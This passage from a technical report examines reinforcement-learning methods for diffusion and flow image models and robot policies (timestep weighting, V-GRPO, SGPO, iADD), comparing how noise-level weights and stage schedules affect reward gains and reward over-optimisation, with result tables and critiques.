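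However, distance from the original model is only a rough guide to damage. On FLUX.2, Flow-DPPO and Flow-GRPO reached almost the same GenEval2 score, and Flow-DPPO's divergence from the original model was less than a quarter of Flow-GRPO's. Yet its PickScore on other prompts was only 0.43 points higher. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) offers an explanation based on language models, which is that a limit on distance permits some outputs on which the reward model is unreliable and forbids some on which it is reliable. A method that directly estimated where the reward model is reliable could let the trained model move further from the original without overoptimising than a KL penalty could.

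Wang, Liang and colleagues accept that GRPO-Guard can't remove reward hacking that stems from the reward model itself. They suggest larger reward models, but these take a lot of compute in GRPO because every update requires scores for many images. *GARDO* (2025) uses regularisation that takes uncertainty into account, and doesn't address clipping. When trained on HPSv2, it scored higher on rewards not used in training than both FLUX.1 and Flow-GRPO with a KL penalty. The survey by Liu, He and Li also describes data-regularised diffusion reinforcement learning, which penalises divergence from a set of real data. Its developers tested it with over a million GPU hours of experiments and 10,000 human judgements.

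## Weights that depend on the task and the stage of training

Clipping rules and noise-aware weights act on the probabilities of the sampler's own steps. Other reward-based methods score finished images, add fresh noise to them as Diffusion-DPO does, and train on the denoising errors. Because these methods never use the sampler's step probabilities, they have no default weights from the sampler, and the designer has to choose how much each noise level counts. Recent work suggests that the best choice depends on the task and changes during training.

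### A denoising loss in place of the path

These methods rest on the evidence lower bound (ELBO), a computable quantity that never exceeds the log-probability of a finished image. For a flow model,

$$\log p_\theta(x_0)\ \ge\ \text{const}-\mathbb E_{t,\epsilon}\Big[\frac{1-t}{t}\,\|v_\theta(x_t,t)-(\epsilon-x_0)\|^2\Big].$$

Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *V-GRPO*, replace $(1-t)/t$ with a weight $\omega(t)$ of the designer's choice. They call the resulting average error $L_\theta(x_0)$ and use

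$$\rho=\exp\big(L_{\text{old}}(x_0)-L_\theta(x_0)\big)$$

as the importance ratio in GRPO. An image that the current model denoises better than the sampling model did has a ratio above 1. Each image has a single ratio, and the sampler can be deterministic because the loss doesn't depend on how the image was made. The ratio is only a stand-in, since the difference between two lower bounds says nothing certain about the difference between the log-probabilities.

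*Rethinking the Design Space of Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models* (Choi, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared three weights by training Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on GenEval. Only the exact weight, $(1-t)/t$, did not train well. It grows without limit as denoising approaches the finished image, like the peak that Diffusion-DPO drops. A constant weight on velocity errors trained stably and scored about the same as an adaptive weight, which divides each squared error in the predicted clean image by that error's average absolute size.

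Their fastest method reached a GenEval score of 0.95 about 4.7 times as fast as Flow-GRPO. Most of this speedup comes from the deterministic sampler, which needs ten steps where the noisy one needs about 40. With the noisy sampler, the ELBO method was only 1.24 times as fast.

V-GRPO uses the same adaptive weight. On FLUX, removing it lowered the reward only slightly, but training became unstable when the images in a group did not share the same noise levels and noise. These two studies suggest that the weight matters little once the peak at low noise levels is gone, although *Timestep Weighting* reports much larger effects.

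### Six image rewards and several robots

The experiments in *Timestep Weighting* use a family of weights with one parameter, $\alpha$. The paper puts noise at time 0, so in this report's flow time the weight on squared velocity errors is

$$\omega_\alpha(t)\propto t^{\,2(1-\alpha)}.$$

A smaller $\alpha$ puts more weight on higher noise levels. At $\alpha=1$, velocity errors count equally at all noise levels, and $\alpha=0$ is equivalent to a constant weight on errors in the predicted clean image. The table shows how each weight is spread over the noise levels.

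| $\alpha$ | Weight | Share above $t=0.75$ | Share below $t=0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 25% | 50% |
| 0 | $t^2$ | 58% | 13% |
| −1 | $t^4$ | 76% | 3% |
| −3 | $t^8$ | 92% | 0.2% |

The researchers applied the weight by sampling some noise levels more often than others. They also rescaled the loss so that it started at the same value for every $\alpha$, which separates the shape of the weight from its overall strength.

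The image model generates 32-by-32-pixel pictures and was first trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The researchers then trained it on six rewards, for at most 800 updates. In the next table, the best $\alpha$ comes from a grid between −1 and 2, with three runs per setting. The last column gives the average reward over updates 20 to 200 at $\alpha=-1$ and $-2$, minus the reward at $\alpha=0$.

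| Reward | What scores well | Best $\alpha$ | Early lead of noisier weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-A35 | A car, with red in one region | −1 | 0.128 |
| CLIP | A car, as judged by CLIP | −1 | 0.092 |
| Mixed | A car, with fine red texture in one region | −1 | 0.056 |
| SimCLR | A car, as judged by another image network | −1 | 0.053 |
| Digit7 | A handwritten seven, centred, with a clear border | −0.5 | 0.014 |
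| Edge | The edge statistics of the training photographs | 0 | −0.003 |

The lowest value on this grid was best for four rewards, and on a wider grid $\alpha=-3$ was best for both CLIP and Mixed. On the CLIP reward, the average peak was 0.865 at $\alpha=-3$ and 0.387 at $\alpha=0$. Changing the overall scale of the loss by up to a factor of two either way rarely changed the best $\alpha$. The main exception was Mixed, where keeping the weight chosen at the standard scale could lower the result by up to 0.127.

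No single weight was best on all six rewards, but some wrong choices lowered the score much more than others. On Digit7, $\alpha=-2$ scored 0.602 and the best fixed weight scored 0.654, a far smaller gap than the one for CLIP at $\alpha=0$. Emphasizing noisy levels is therefore a fairly safe default for this image model.

The robot controllers learned from scratch, without demonstrations. Some used Flow Policy Optimization (FPO), which normally gives errors in the predicted noise a constant weight. Others used its successor, FPO++, which normally gives velocity errors a constant weight. Multiplying FPO's loss by $t^{2(1-\alpha)}$ with $\alpha=0.5$ raised the average peak return from 164 to 193 on Acrobot, a two-link pendulum that has to swing upright, and from 713 to 760 on Walker. On Spot, a four-legged robot, FPO++ did best with its normal weight, scoring 314, against 233 at $\alpha=0.5$.

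These figures average each run's peak training reward, so a run that collapses after a good start still counts at its peak. None of the image experiments tracks a gold score. The figures therefore show which weights raise the training reward most, but not which lead to overoptimisation.

### Do different noise levels agree?

To find out why the weight matters, the researchers computed a separate parameter gradient for each of 12 ranges of noise levels. To first order, an update changes the loss in range $c$ by

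$$\Delta L_c\approx-\eta\sum_b\omega_b\,g_c\cdot g_b,$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $g_b$ the gradient from range $b$. If two gradients point the same way, training on one range also helps the other. If they point in opposite directions, the weights decide which range improves.

Ranges within one batch share the same images and advantages, which makes their gradients look more alike than they are. The researchers therefore took the cosine between gradients from independent batches:

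$$C_{bc}=\mathbb E\left[\frac{g_b}{\|g_b\|}\cdot\frac{g'_c}{\|g'_c\|}\right],$$

with the prime marking the second batch. A value near zero is ambiguous. The two ranges may have stable but unrelated directions, or their directions may change from batch to batch.

In successful image runs, only a few neighbouring noise ranges had gradients that pointed in similar directions. Much of the remaining disagreement was random, since at 75 of 80 checkpoints the gradient's variation between batches was larger than its estimated stable part. Results varied more across robot tasks. On Cartpole, the average cosine stayed between 0.78 and 0.91 throughout training, but on the humanoid G1 it never exceeded 0.1, although both learned from scratch. Late in Walker's training, gradients from noisy ranges were aligned with one another (0.54), as were those from clean ranges (0.38), but the two groups pointed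 in opposing directions (−0.31). In this case, unequal weights determine which noise levels the update favours.

Agreement doesn't indicate how well training is going. With $\alpha=0$, agreement rose on Auto-A35 and SimCLR while the reward fell, but on CLIP both fell. On the four-legged robot Go2, agreement late in training averaged 0.08 for the better of two weights and 0.43 for the worse one. The cosines describe how noise levels interact, but we can't yet use them to choose a weight.

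### The behavioural-gap hypothesis

*Timestep Weighting* proposes that the best weight depends on the gap between the model's current behaviour and behaviour that earns a high reward. A pretrained image model that needs to adjust its existing behaviour should learn at noisy levels first and cleaner ones later. A robot that starts with no useful behaviour should first learn across a broad range of noise levels, then concentrate on the noisy ones. The researchers tested this with schedules that change $\alpha$ during training.

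| Task | Change in $\alpha$ | Peak with schedule | Peak with best fixed $\alpha$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed | −3 to −0.5 | 0.987 | 0.908 |
| CLIP | −3 to 0 | 0.911 | 0.865 |
| Digit7 | −2 to 1 | 0.690 | 0.654 |
| Acrobot | 1 to 0.25 | 208 | 193 |
| Walker | 1 to 0.5 | 780 | 760 |

The most striking evidence that timing matters comes from Digit7. Runs with $\alpha$ fixed at 1 reached only 0.311, but starting on noisy levels and then moving to $\alpha = 1$ gave the best result of any schedule or fixed weight in this comparison. The robot results are less certain, because separate batches of runs with $\alpha$ fixed at 0.5 reached 214 on Acrobot and 816 on Walker, higher than the schedules.

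The researchers designed the image schedules after seeing the learning curves of fixed weights, so these results do not test a prediction made in advance. A simpler method performed almost as well, reaching 0.899 on CLIP. It measures once, before training, how consistently the images in a batch would produce the same change at each noise level, gives more weight to the consistent levels, and then keeps the weights fixed. Attempts to update such a weight during training had mixed results, and one version failed in all 33 runs.

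### SGPO: a different reward for each stage of generation

Stage-Guided Per-step Optimization (SGPO), the method of Yan, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Explore or Converge?*, divides each generation path into three stages. The first ends when the signal-to-noise ratio settles into a steady trend. The second ends when the predicted finished image stops changing much in how well it matches the prompt, according to CLIP. With $\hat x_0$ for that prediction, $\Delta E$ for the change in its CLIP score from one step to the next, and $x_T$ for the starting noise, the rewards are:

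| Stage | Reward for a step | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Early | $\lambda_t\|x_t-x_T\|^2$ | Move away from the starting noise |
| Middle | $r(x_0,c)+\Delta E\,\|\hat x_0(x_t)-\hat x_0(x_{t-1})\|^2$ | Raise the final reward and explore |
| Late | $-\tfrac12\|\hat x_0(x_t)-x_0^{\text{pre}}\|^2$ | Stay close to the pretrained model's image, $x_0^{\text{pre}}$ |

The exploration term rewards a large change in the predicted image if the change improves the match with the prompt, and penalises it otherwise. SGPO applies the preference reward $r$ only in the middle stage, in effect giving it a weight of zero in the early and late stages.

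Yan and colleagues justify this with a theorem that uncertainty about the finished image shrinks as generation proceeds. They infer that early steps are too loosely tied to the final reward to learn from. This doesn't follow, because high uncertainty means that much of the image is still undetermined, and the early steps may determine it. In the single-step noise experiments described earlier, the largest differences in reward came from early steps.

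To test for reward hacking, they trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 with each method until the aesthetic score was near 6.0, then compared other measures. The Inception Score, like LPIPS, measures diversity here, and a lower FID is better. B²-DiffuRL is a rival method that trains the late steps first and works backwards.

| Model | Aesthetic score (proxy) | ImageReward | FID | LPIPS | Inception Score |
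|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 5.51 | 0.916 | – | 0.646 | 30.3 |
| DDPO | 6.00 | 0.897 | 95.2 | 0.601 | 26.2 |
| TDPO | 6.07 | 0.676 | 101.4 | 0.517 | 26.0 |
| B²-DiffuRL | 6.03 | 0.965 | 53.3 | 0.647 | 26.2 |
| SGPO | 5.97 | 0.998 | 49.4 | 0.653 | 29.8 |

SGPO preserved diversity and raised ImageReward, while both fell with DDPO. The comparison slightly favours SGPO because its proxy score was a little lower. TDPO's poor result conflicts with its developers' finding that it reduced overoptimisation. At aesthetic scores above 7, SGPO's other measures also began to decline, though they remained better than those of the other methods.

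An ablation with PickScore as the reward casts doubt on the importance of the stages. The aesthetic score, used here as a gold score, was 5.31 for the baseline and 5.81 for full SGPO. It was 5.73 with only the middle-stage reward and 5.67 with a fixed exploration reward at every stage. The fixed reward also gave nearly the same Inception Score as the middle-stage reward and reached the target PickScore sooner (8.0 hours against 9.0). Much of the benefit may therefore come from the exploration term. Adding the early-stage reward to the middle-stage one mainly saved time, cutting training from 9.0 to 6.8 hours.

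### iADD: from a few steps to all of them

*iADD* (Neupane, Adhikari and colleagues, 2026) trains 5 of 20 denoising steps at first, then 10, 15 and finally all 20, with ten rounds of training at each stage. It also splits each generation path into four after the fifth step. At three later points it drops the branches whose predicted images score poorly and copies those that score well.

Two arguments support the schedule. The first is that a change in the predicted noise at step $t$ is multiplied by the sampler's coefficient for that step and by the effect of all later steps before it reaches the finished image. Neupane and colleagues argue that the product of these two factors is largest at high noise, so the first few trained steps should be noisy ones. The second argument is that each trained step slightly narrows the range of images the model can produce, so training fewer steps preserves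 more variety.

The first argument holds for coarse features, but in the earlier Gaussian example, later steps had more influence on texture. The second argument assumes that training some steps leaves the others unchanged, even though all steps share one network. Measurements still partly supported it. The range of outputs narrowed less in a model trained on few steps than in one trained on all of them, a difference of 3.7 standard errors.

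The table gives results for Stable Diffusion 1.4 on prompts such as "a cat playing chess", with CLIPScore as the reward. The success rate is the share of images with a CLIPScore above a fixed threshold, measured on the prompts that were hardest for the untrained model.

| Method | CLIPScore (proxy) | Inception Score | LPIPS | Success on hard prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DanceGRPO | 0.389 | 1.275 | 0.762 | 62% |
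| iADD | 0.383 | 1.304 | 0.769 | 78% |
| iADD with GRPO's advantage | 0.413 | 1.294 | 0.778 | 88% |

This Inception Score uses CLIP's own image features, so it isn't independent of the reward. LPIPS is, and it shows smaller differences.

A test on furnished rooms gives better evidence on reward hacking. The reward depended only on whether a television stand faced a bed, and Neupane and colleagues measured the share of objects that collided once all methods had reached the same reward. It was 59% with iADD, 63% with DDPO and 64% with B²-DiffuRL, up from 54% before training. The increase with iADD was therefore about half the increase with DDPO.

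It is unclear how much of this comes from the schedule. Training any five steps kept more diversity than training all 20 at a similar reward, and with branching, steps from anywhere on the path did better than late steps alone. Neither comparison included noisy steps alone. The schedule alone barely changed the time DDPO needed to reach a fixed reward (2.46 GPU hours against 2.55). Full iADD took 7.43 GPU hours, mainly because it scores images repeatedly during generation.

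SGPO and iADD treat early steps in opposite ways, and both beat DDPO. Each also adds a way to explore, which may matter more than its schedule.

### Object layout and fine texture

Auto-A35 and Edge allow a direct test of the behavioural-gap hypothesis. Auto-A35 is partly a layout reward, because it rewards red in a particular place on a car. Before reward training, the model draws all ten classes and has no tendency to put red there, so it must change what it draws and where. Noisy levels determine both, so the hypothesis predicts a small $\alpha$. Edge rewards fine texture, and the model already produces fairly natural images. It only has to learn detail, so $\alpha$ should be larger.

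The results agree, with a best $\alpha$ of −1 for Auto-A35 and 0 for Edge. Another measurement also supports this explanation of the gap. When the researchers added a faint fine-grained disturbance to the untrained model's images, the Edge reward rose by 0.010 on average and the Auto-A35 reward fell by 0.004, so the images did lack fine detail by Edge's standard.

However, the same prediction follows from the simpler rule that coarse rewards need noisy levels and fine rewards need cleaner ones, whatever the model. Digit7 distinguishes the two explanations. A seven on a blank page is almost entirely a matter of layout, so the simpler rule predicts a strongly negative $\alpha$, but the best values were −0.5 and 0, close to those for Edge. The hypothesis can explain this result, since a model trained on photographs has to learn digits at every noise level, but it did not predict it. Mixed also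 fits the hypothesis better than the rule. Texture adds little reward until the picture contains a car, and Mixed gained most from moving towards cleaner levels during training.

Experiments on larger models have added little evidence so far. In single runs with V-GRPO's method, the GenEval reward, which depends on objects and their positions, scored highest at $\alpha=0$. Text rendering depends on fine strokes but scored highest at $\alpha=-1$, the reverse of what the simple rule predicts. The researchers found large differences between random seeds in this setting, so neither result is strong evidence.

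A cleaner test would keep the reward fixed and change the starting model. If the gap matters, the best $\alpha$ for Digit7 should change when the model has already learned to draw digits, whereas it should stay the same if only the reward matters. The existing comparison between pretrained image models and untrained robots can't separate these explanations, because the task, the network and the training algorithm also differ.
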